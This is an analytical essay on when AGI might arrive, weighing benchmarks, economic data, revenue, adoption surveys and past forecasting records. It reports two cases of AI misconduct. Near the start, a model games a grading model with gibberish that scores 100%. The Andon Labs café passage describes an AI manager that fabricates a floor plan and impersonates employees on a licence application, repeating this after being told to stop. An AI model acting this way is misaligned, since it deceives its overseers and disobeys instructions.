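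A business strategy can't be checked against a known answer, and its results may take years to appear. People could grade a model's attempts, but grading a million of them at 20 minutes each would take 333,000 hours, or about 167 working years. A second model could grade them cheaply, but the first model learns to exploit the grader's errors. Karpathy describes a case in which a model's scores suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the grading model rated at 100%. Engineers can train the grader to reject such output, but the next version will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thinks training against such a grader might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 1,000.

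Part of the gap also exists because AI companies choose to focus on coding. Programmers are expensive, so the companies can charge a lot for coding models, and better coding speeds up their own research.

Scores on tests of less tidy work started low but have risen. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat human experts about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. People graded the 2025 answers and AI models graded the 2026 ones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

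AI models still run a simulated business much less profitably than a good human player probably would. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while the designers think a good human player would make over $60,000. If that growth rate continued, models would pass $60,000 in about nine more months.

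AI managers have done worse in real shops. Andon Labs put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas, arranged electricity and ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no way to cook them. It made up a floor plan for a seating permit. It also impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The San Francisco shop went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many cafés run by people fail too, so the losses are weak evidence that AI manages badly. The forged applications are stronger evidence, because a human manager who did that twice would probably be fired.

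Nobody knows whether the gap is closing. Wiblin found no test that could compare the two rates of improvement, because no common scale measures both the quality of a proof and how well a café is run. METR's messier tasks don't settle the question. Models improved on them at the usual pace, but these too had to be tasks that a computer could score.

Whether present methods will fall short depends largely on how much training on checkable work improves other skills. If the spillover is strong, these methods may need only more time, but otherwise companies could build systems that are superhuman at programming and still mediocre at management. Patel takes it as a sign of weak spillover that companies pay doctors and other experts to write training material for one skill after another. He also cites Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing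 to produce a gain like that between two generations of GPT. If computing grew fourfold each year, that would take ten years. Yet Wiblin reads Epoch AI's index as having risen two to three times as fast since the first reasoning models in September 2024 as it did before, so either Ord's estimate was too pessimistic or something besides reinforcement learning was contributing.

### How quickly breakthroughs could come

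Kahn reported that Hassabis said at Davos that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, for example in long-term memory or in learning from a few examples, but still gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade.

These views are easy to reconcile with a rough calculation. Karpathy says he has lived through two or three shifts that changed the whole field in about 15 years. Take the higher figure, one every five years on average, and suppose that they arrive at random:

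| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% |

Hassabis's 50% lies between the table's five-year figures for one breakthrough and two. If breakthroughs came twice as often, because far more people now work on AI or because AI helps them, the ten-year figures would apply after five years. Karpathy's estimate of a decade implies a faster rate than the table assumes. Four advances would have to come about every 2.7 years on average to have a 50% chance of all arriving within ten years, so he presumably has smaller steps in mind than the shifts he remembers.

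The table may be too optimistic, because not every breakthrough will supply the missing ability. For example, one of the shifts Karpathy counts is the enthusiasm for training AI on video games, which he now considers a misstep. The table also leaves out the time needed to turn an idea into a working product, though that can be short. Reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and about 15 months later programmers were leaving agents to work on their own for hours.

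## What AI in use shows

Another way to judge how close AGI might be is to look at what people already do with AI. The commentator Richard Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but says this makes the lack of upheaval "even more puzzling". He asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

### The economy four years before AGI

Even if AGI were due in about 2030, an ordinary economy in 2026 would not be surprising. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, close to its recent average. Under the assumption that AI surpasses people at most tasks by the end of 2030, the economists expected 3.3% and the AI experts 3.7%.

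Growth could easily miss these forecasts by more than the difference between them. If the economists' ranges are roughly bell curves, average growth of 2.5% is about two-thirds as likely with rapid AI progress as it is overall. A forecaster who started from the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress should therefore drop only to about 9% after five years of such growth:

14% × 2/3 ≈ 9%

Someone who thinks AGI would cause explosive economic growth could learn more from a year of ordinary growth, but only once AGI was close enough to affect the economy.

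Unemployment data are also inconclusive so far. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The US rate was still below 5% in May 2026 (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*), but most of the five years remained.

Economists' estimates of AI's effects differ greatly, partly because economists assume different kinds of AI. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite a model by Anton Korinek of an economy with AGI, in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. Acemoglu was forecasting the effects of limited AI, so his estimate isn't evidence that AGI is far away.

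Well before national output changes, AI companies' sales should multiply, more firms should use AI for more of their work, and software companies should produce more with the same staff. Hiring might also weaken in the jobs that AI does best.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, and predicts that AI's economic and social effects will take decades. It separates AI methods, the applications built on them, and their adoption, which move at different speeds.

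Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides the process into four steps, with programming as his example:

1. Models get better at writing code.
2. Companies turn those models into usable products, such as coding agents.
3. Programmers learn by trial and error how to work with the agents.
4. Organisations rebuild themselves around what the agents can do. Companies might, for instance, stop buying software and make their own.

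He thinks the last step takes decades and has hardly begun, even in programming.

His precedent is the slow electrification of factories. Before electricity, one large steam engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator, which didn't work well. Electricity's main advantage is that it can deliver power wherever a machine needs it, and the gains came when owners used this to lay out their factories around the assembly line. The change also required different training, hiring practices and labour laws, so the gains took decades.

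Steam also took time to benefit the economy. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain saw gains from steam only after 1830, partly because the sectors using it were at first a small part of the economy. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy becomes 50% more productive, total output rises by only about 1%.

Narayanan also thinks there may be good reasons to adopt AI slowly. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can hand those tasks over. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, in which case someone has to check everything. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to detect wrong answers, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

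None of this requires AI progress to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Narayanan agrees that AGI already exists in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy if people spent a couple of decades adapting to them. He could therefore accept a company leader's date for AGI and still reject the leader's forecast of what happens next.

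### Whether AI could spread faster

One reply is that electricity needed wires, motors and new buildings, whereas AI reaches anyone with an internet connection. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", because people with access to a tool may not use it much or change how they work. ChatGPT's early growth soon slowed, and it apparently took about a year to gain its second 100 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day.

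The last example also supports the other side. Use of reasoning rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a reasoning model automatically. One product update removed a barrier that had lasted almost a year. Updates can remove some other barriers to adoption too, but not ones like a hospital's legal liability.

The stronger reply is that AI could help to deploy itself. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, AI that matched people at most tasks could connect itself to a company's databases, write the training manual and work out which jobs to reorganise. New companies could also organise their work around AI from the start and take customers from older ones.

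Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. New medical treatments often need trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. These examples support the argument for medicine and public infrastructure, but it is less convincing for advertising or bookkeeping, where regulators have less control and customers can switch to a cheaper firm. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

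### Revenue

AI companies' sales figures point most clearly to speed. They are usually given as annualised revenue, which is roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, quoted in Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew in early 2026 at a rate that would multiply them about 80-fold in a year, or triple them each quarter, according to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026). The company had planned for tenfold growth over the year.

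The later figures come from press reports. In mid-August 2026, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion. Axios, citing unnamed people, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. A rise of that size in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two reports may not have counted the same things. A single unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

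If both of the highest figures are right, the two companies together sell about $135 billion a year. That is about 0.45% of US output, which is roughly $30 trillion, and some of their customers are abroad. The economy as a whole could therefore look normal even while their sales grow very fast. The table shows what would happen if those sales tripled every year:

| Year | Combined sales | Share of 2026 US output |
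|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $135 billion | 0.45% |
| 2027 | $405 billion | 1.4% |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 4% |
| 2029 | $3.6 trillion | 12% |
| 2030 | $10.9 trillion | 36% |

Companies this large have never kept up such growth, and reaching the figure in the last row would require AI to take over a large part of the world's paid work. But AI sales would still be a small share of output in 2028, two years earlier. One forecast of AI revenue from 2025 has already proved too low.

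Revenue shows that customers think AI is worth paying for, or at least worth trying, but not how much they gain from it. A firm that buys coding agents for all its programmers adds to Anthropic's sales immediately, whether or not they ever produce better software.

### Adoption and profits

Adoption looks much slower in government surveys. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from about 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

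If the share of US firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% by early 2031. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, with the fastest growth in the middle, and such a curve through the same two data points reaches 50% around the end of 2029. Neither date is reliable, because rounding alone could change the four-point rise by a quarter. The measure also counts small and large firms equally and doesn't show how much each firm uses AI.

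AI's effect on productivity depends heavily on how much people use it. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank from 2025 or earlier, cites estimates that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. At that rate, the gain would be about 5% if workers used AI for 20% of their hours, which might not require any more users.

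Large companies have moved faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of surveyed companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

That flat 37% is some evidence against the view that AI will transform business soon, especially since McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and has little reason to understate the benefits. But McKinsey asked only whether there was any effect. A company whose profits rose by 1% because of AI in 2025 and by 10% in 2026 would count the same in both years. Companies that compete hard may also have to pass their savings on to customers, which would help the economy without raising profits.

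### More code, fewer results

Software should show the effects of AI first, because AI is good at coding and programmers adopted agents early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can stand behind. Narayanan estimates that writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a 180% increase, and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by 27%:

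1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.27

This is close to the 30% rise in releases, but the match is partly luck, since 180% is the highest estimate and the figure of one third is a guess. The explanation is also incomplete, because if each release needed as much code as before, coding activity would have risen by only about 30% too. Developers must be writing more code per release, or writing a lot of code that they never release.

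In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers were making about twice the baseline number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. That is a large increase, but far less than the twelvefold productivity gain that some Anthropic staff reported with a stronger, unreleased model. Part of the doubling could come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

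So far, programmers have become more productive without mass unemployment. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of ability. They add that most other professions have more legal protection than programming does. The profession has changed greatly before. According to DeLong's *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995, and by 2025 it had 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers.

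But their conclusion goes further than the evidence. By their own account, AI in 2026 speeds up only the coding and leaves the deciding and delivering to people. Employment figures from 2026 therefore can't show what would happen with AGI, which on most definitions could do all three.

### Young workers

The most disputed evidence on jobs concerns early-career workers. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they put the gap at 19%.

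AI is an obvious possible cause of the fall in junior employment. Junior staff often do the well-defined tasks that AI handles best, and the 2025 study found limited effects on older workers in the same occupations. Karger and colleagues note that wages in the exposed jobs rose while employment fell, as one would expect if firms kept fewer but more experienced people.

Other studies they cite make this explanation less certain. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. If AI were replacing junior staff directly, employers that used it should have cut back more than those that didn't. Changes in demand, the supply of young workers or how firms organise work could have caused the decline instead. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations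 in the United States had stayed broadly stable.

The Danish result doesn't completely rule out an effect of AI on the hiring of young people. A firm that hasn't adopted AI might still stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt it soon, or because it is losing business to firms that have. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's. The best test would be to compare similar American firms that adopted AI at different times and see whether each firm hired fewer young people afterwards.

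Even if AI caused the whole gap, AGI wouldn't necessarily be close. A tool that drafts contracts well enough to replace a trainee can still be far from replacing an experienced lawyer. The gap would be better evidence of general ability if it spread to experienced workers.

### From deployment back to capability

Weak economic effects have at least two possible causes. AI may still be unable to do most jobs, or companies may be slow to use it for jobs it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change in both cases, so another year of flat profits wouldn't show which is true. Deployment data can directly test forecasts of growth and unemployment, but they are only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive.

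Strong effects would be more informative than weak ones, which may only mean that companies are failing to use a capable system. But companies can't get good work out of an incapable system for long. If software firms with the same staff began to release several times as many products that people used, it would be hard to argue that AI was good only at benchmarks. AI companies' revenue growth is the closest thing to such evidence so far, though customers can spend more on AI than they gain from it.

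The company that builds the first AGI might also use it only for its own research for months, as Anthropic has done with its most capable internal models. Sales, surveys of firms and employment figures would then show nothing unusual, even though AGI already existed.

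## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting human-level AI for more than sixty years, so some of the dates they predicted have already passed. Other forecasts were about narrower things, such as test scores and sales, and could be checked within a year or two.

### Dates that have passed

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", according to Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Other accounts date the sentence to 1965. Simon published a book on automation and management in each of those years, according to Heukelom (2007) in *What Simon Says*. An online guide to his work, *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, treats the two as one book under two titles, which may explain the conflicting dates. The prediction was wrong whether the deadline was 1980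 or 1985.

Marvin Minsky of MIT set a much closer deadline. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a magazine article about a robot in California, Darrach (1970) quotes him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky said the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would become a genius a few months later. Many of the other researchers Darrach asked thought this too optimistic, and a common reply was "give us 15 years", which also proved too short. Minsky's exact words are less certain than Simon's because they come from a reporter who got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

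| Forecaster | Year | What would arrive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1960 or 1965 | Machines able to do any human work | 1980 or 1985 |
| Claude Shannon | 1961 | Something close to the robots of science fiction | 1971–1976 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 |
| Shane Legg | 2008 | Human-level AI | Mid-2020s |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2015 | AI better than people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition | 2020–2025 |
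| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 |

Facebook missed the goal Zuckerberg was describing, but he may not have expected to meet it. Legg's entry is slightly earlier than the 2028 date he has kept since 2011.

Musk's forecast is the hardest to judge because "smarter" has no agreed test. He called it a guess, and Morris (2024) reported it in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. By 2025, AI models contained more factual knowledge than any one person. But Musk now expects AI that can do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which suggests that the 2025 systems fell short of what he had in mind.

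### Why every expired date was too early

Until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. Someone who predicted in 1960 that AGI would arrive in 2200 may turn out to be much further off than Simon, but nobody can know that yet. Whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2100, every forecast whose date has passed by 2029 will have failed. The old failures are therefore weak evidence that today's forecasts are too early, but better evidence that people who know AI well can be confident and still be wrong by decades.

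The famous failed forecasts also aren't a fair sample of what experts thought. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". A quarter of the respondents correctly answered "more than 50 years", but they are rarely quoted.

Mitchell gives several reasons why optimists went wrong, two of which bear on current forecasts. They treated every impressive result as a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. They also judged how hard a task would be for a computer by how hard people find it, but chess and algebra turned out to be much easier for computers than recognising objects or walking down a crowded street. The robot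 that Darrach admired could push a block off a platform, and its makers thought it could gather rocks on the moon, but it understood only about 100 words of English.

People can still make both mistakes, for instance by treating skill at software as a step towards every other human ability. But the comparison with 1970 is limited because current models use language fluently, which was one of the main things the early systems couldn't do.

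Sceptics have made mistakes as well. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, and thought AI's cycle of booms and collapses was likely to continue. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next year, and the boom has since grown. A collapse may still come, but her forecast can't be proved wrong because she gave no date.

### Always twenty years away

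In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away against 95 published predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. An even spread over the following 75 years would have put only about eight in any ten-year period. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and those had clustered in much the same way.

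One proposed explanation for why researchers predict AI in about twenty years is that such a date makes their work seem important but is too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

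The data are rough, partly because Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. For a group of experts he used the median member's date, so a poll of many people counted the same as one person's remark. When someone gave a date only for superintelligence, or for a system slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this was a mistake, as they have since accepted. In *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, AI Impacts explained that they had misread a column in a spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, and they took it to record whether the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and four others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong then compared four more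 suitable groups:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the clustering remained in every group except the last. In the table, as in the present dispute, people working on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This difference existed years before anyone was selling chatbots.

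The AI Impacts surveys only partly fit the joke. In the last two rounds, researchers expected to wait 24 and 18 years for HLMI, which is within the usual range, as is the 24 years that LEAP's experts expected to wait for AGI. But in the 2016 survey the expected wait was 45 years, and it would have stayed about the same across surveys if researchers had answered from habit alone. Most company leaders' dates, like Minsky's, are too close to fit the pattern.

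### Milestones from the 2016 survey

Forecasts of narrower achievements can be checked sooner. In 2016 AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would be able to do specific tasks, and Levermore (2023) checked their forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The researchers' Brier score, or average squared error, was 0.21. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the researchers did slightly better than guessing.

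Their timing was about right on average. The score worsened to 0.26 when Levermore made every expected wait 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 when he shortened the waits by the same factor. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* similarly found that six milestones had arrived later than the researchers' median dates and six earlier. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI still couldn't beat people at the video game *Angry Birds*.

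Levermore's count was probably conservative, because he included only what companies had shown in public and left out GPT-4, which OpenAI released later that month. Adding it would have made the researchers' forecasts look slower.

Grace and colleagues report that the 2022 and 2023 surveys repeated 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, and that the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later. If the 2016 dates were about right, many of the newer ones were probably too late.

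AI has probably reached one mathematics milestone much earlier than researchers forecast. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers put proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals among the slowest milestones, with a median date after about the mid-2030s. If a top journal would have accepted the disproof that OpenAI's model produced in May 2026, AI reached that milestone many years before the median date.

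### LEAP's early results

LEAP's experts underestimated AI progress on at least one coding test. In late 2025 they forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

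A reader's comment on the post makes the jump look smaller. The test had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. Each additional solved problem raises the score by almost seven percentage points, so a forecast of 14% meant expecting a model to solve two. Still, the Institute had also found in earlier work that both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

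In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The public's forecast was already too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts allowed for less than half an hour of further increase in the nearly eight months left in the year.

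The experts' answer implied a particular rate of progress. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings, and there were 255 days left in the year:

255 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 213 days per doubling

That is close to the 207 days METR had measured for 2019 to early 2025, but much longer than the four months in later measurements. The experts' forecast therefore missed the recent acceleration, though part of the jump to Mythos Preview may be noise.

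### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The fullest set of scored forecasts comes from the AI Digest, a publication that asked its readers and followers around the start of 2025 to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the answers of 421 people.

These forecasters expected AGI much sooner than academics do. Half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. About 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

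Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about a third did. The last column of the table shows the share of those ranges that contained the result. Ideally, it would be about 80%.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
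| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

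The benchmark forecasts were good overall, considering how much some scores rose in one year. The largest miss was on Cybench, which some participants had expected to stay hard. Others had thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm regulators. The miss on OSWorld is larger than it first appeared, because Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, though OSWorld also changed during the year.

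The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The table gives two starting values because OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering, and the best known score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. Combining the two produced 40%, which was almost exactly right.

Forecasts about the world outside the tests were worse. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, and the result fell outside many participants' ranges. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants also expected revenue to double or triple, but the three companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2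 billion. Participants also greatly overestimated how many Americans would worry about AI.

They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time:

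(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Three questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill, and OpenAI decided the answers. It also dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year. The error on weapons arose because many participants doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with little training, which Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 can do.

### Short and long timelines, equal scores

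In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. Across the five benchmarks, the average accuracy score was 0.059 for people with longer timelines and −0.014 for those with shorter ones. Higher is better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

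These results don't show which group's AGI dates are more likely to be right. Even in the group with longer timelines, most people expected HLMI by 2040, so longer timelines here don't imply scepticism. The survey didn't test whether typical academics would have done as well.

It also couldn't test the main point on which many forecasters disagree. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores mean, so both could predict the next year's scores perfectly and still give AGI dates decades apart.

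Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. The survey partly supports him, because its forecasters predicted test scores well. The revenue result counts against his view, because even a group that expected very fast progress underestimated how much customers would pay, although spending isn't the same as usefulness.

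### From one year to ten

Forecasting a benchmark a year ahead differs from forecasting AGI in ways that make skill at one a poor guide to skill at the other. Small errors in the rate of growth build up. Someone who expects revenue to triple every year, when it really grows 4.8-fold, is wrong by a factor of 1.6 after one year. If the same error continues for five years, the forecast is wrong by a factor of about ten:

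1.6⁵ ≈ 10

Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts also need feedback to improve. Participants in an annual survey can see where they went wrong and try again the next year, but nobody has yet had a date for AGI proved correct. Levermore similarly cautions that accuracy on the nearer milestones in his results may not predict accuracy on the more distant ones. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

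More forecasts can soon be checked. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over a company's coding in early 2027, and Musk's prediction runs to the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's members now give later dates than their scenario did, so a miss in early 2027 would be little evidence for or against their current views. If AI did take over a company's coding on schedule, that would be much more informative, since few people outside the group expected it so soon.

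## Why leaders and academics give different dates

Leaders and researchers have twice given dates at nearly the same time, so the gap between them is easier to measure. In December 2024, the AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. A month later, Demis Hassabis expected AGI between 2028 and 2030, about 13 years earlier. Using Dario Amodei's date from that same month instead, the gap would be about 15 years. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave 2050 and Hassabis gave 2030, a gap of 20 years.

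There are five main explanations for the gap: leaders and researchers answer different questions, early dates help companies raise money, leaders see unreleased models, surveys are slow and miss some people, and optimists are more likely to join and found AI companies. They overlap, so the years each could explain may add up to more than the gap.

### Different questions

If question wording fully explained the gap, leaders and researchers would give about the same date when asked the same question. Giving company leaders the AI Impacts questionnaire would test this directly. Without that, the best evidence comes from cases where the same person or similar people answered differently worded questions.

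| Who answered | Change in the question | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Asks for years instead of probabilities | 17 years earlier |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Asks about occupations instead of tasks | 56 years later |
| Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | "General" AI instead of "weakly general" AI | 3 years later |
| Shane Legg | Full AGI instead of minimal AGI | 3 to 6 years later |

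The first row probably matters most, because interviewers ask leaders when AGI will arrive, not how likely it is within 40 years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes to the question shift the date by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts combines answers to both versions of the question in its headline date. In 2023, the researchers who had to name years gave 2040, seven years before the combined date. If the gap was the same in 2024, researchers answering the kind of question that leaders get would have said about 2035.

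By AGI, leaders also tend to mean a system that can do cognitive work in a laboratory, while HLMI must also do physical work and cost less than human labour. Judging by Legg and Metaculus, an easier target brings the date forward by three to six years. The two adjustments total 10 to 13 years, so wording could in principle explain nearly all of the first gap. This estimate is generous because Hassabis's AGI is harder to achieve than Legg's minimal version.

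Wording explains much less of the 20-year gap with LEAP, because its panelists were already asked for years and its question excludes physical work. Even if their forecasts included five years for most of the panel to be convinced, 15 years of the gap would remain.

The 56-year effect mainly distorts how people report the disagreement. Comparing a leader's forecast of 2029 with the researchers' estimate of 2098 for full automation of labour gives a gap of 69 years, most of which comes from the choice of question.

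### Money, publicity and independence

An early predicted date for AGI is useful to a company that needs investors. Suppose AGI would bring its owner $100 billion, and investors want a return of 20% a year. That payoff is worth about $48 billion today if it comes in 4 years, but only about $4.5 billion if it comes in 17. An early date also gives talented researchers a reason to join now.

Many researchers regard the leaders' forecasts as marketing, according to *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025), an AFP report in Fortune. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told AFP that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks their warnings serve the same purpose, because a company that says its technology is too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes everyone else dependent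 on it. The Economist made a milder charge, writing that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

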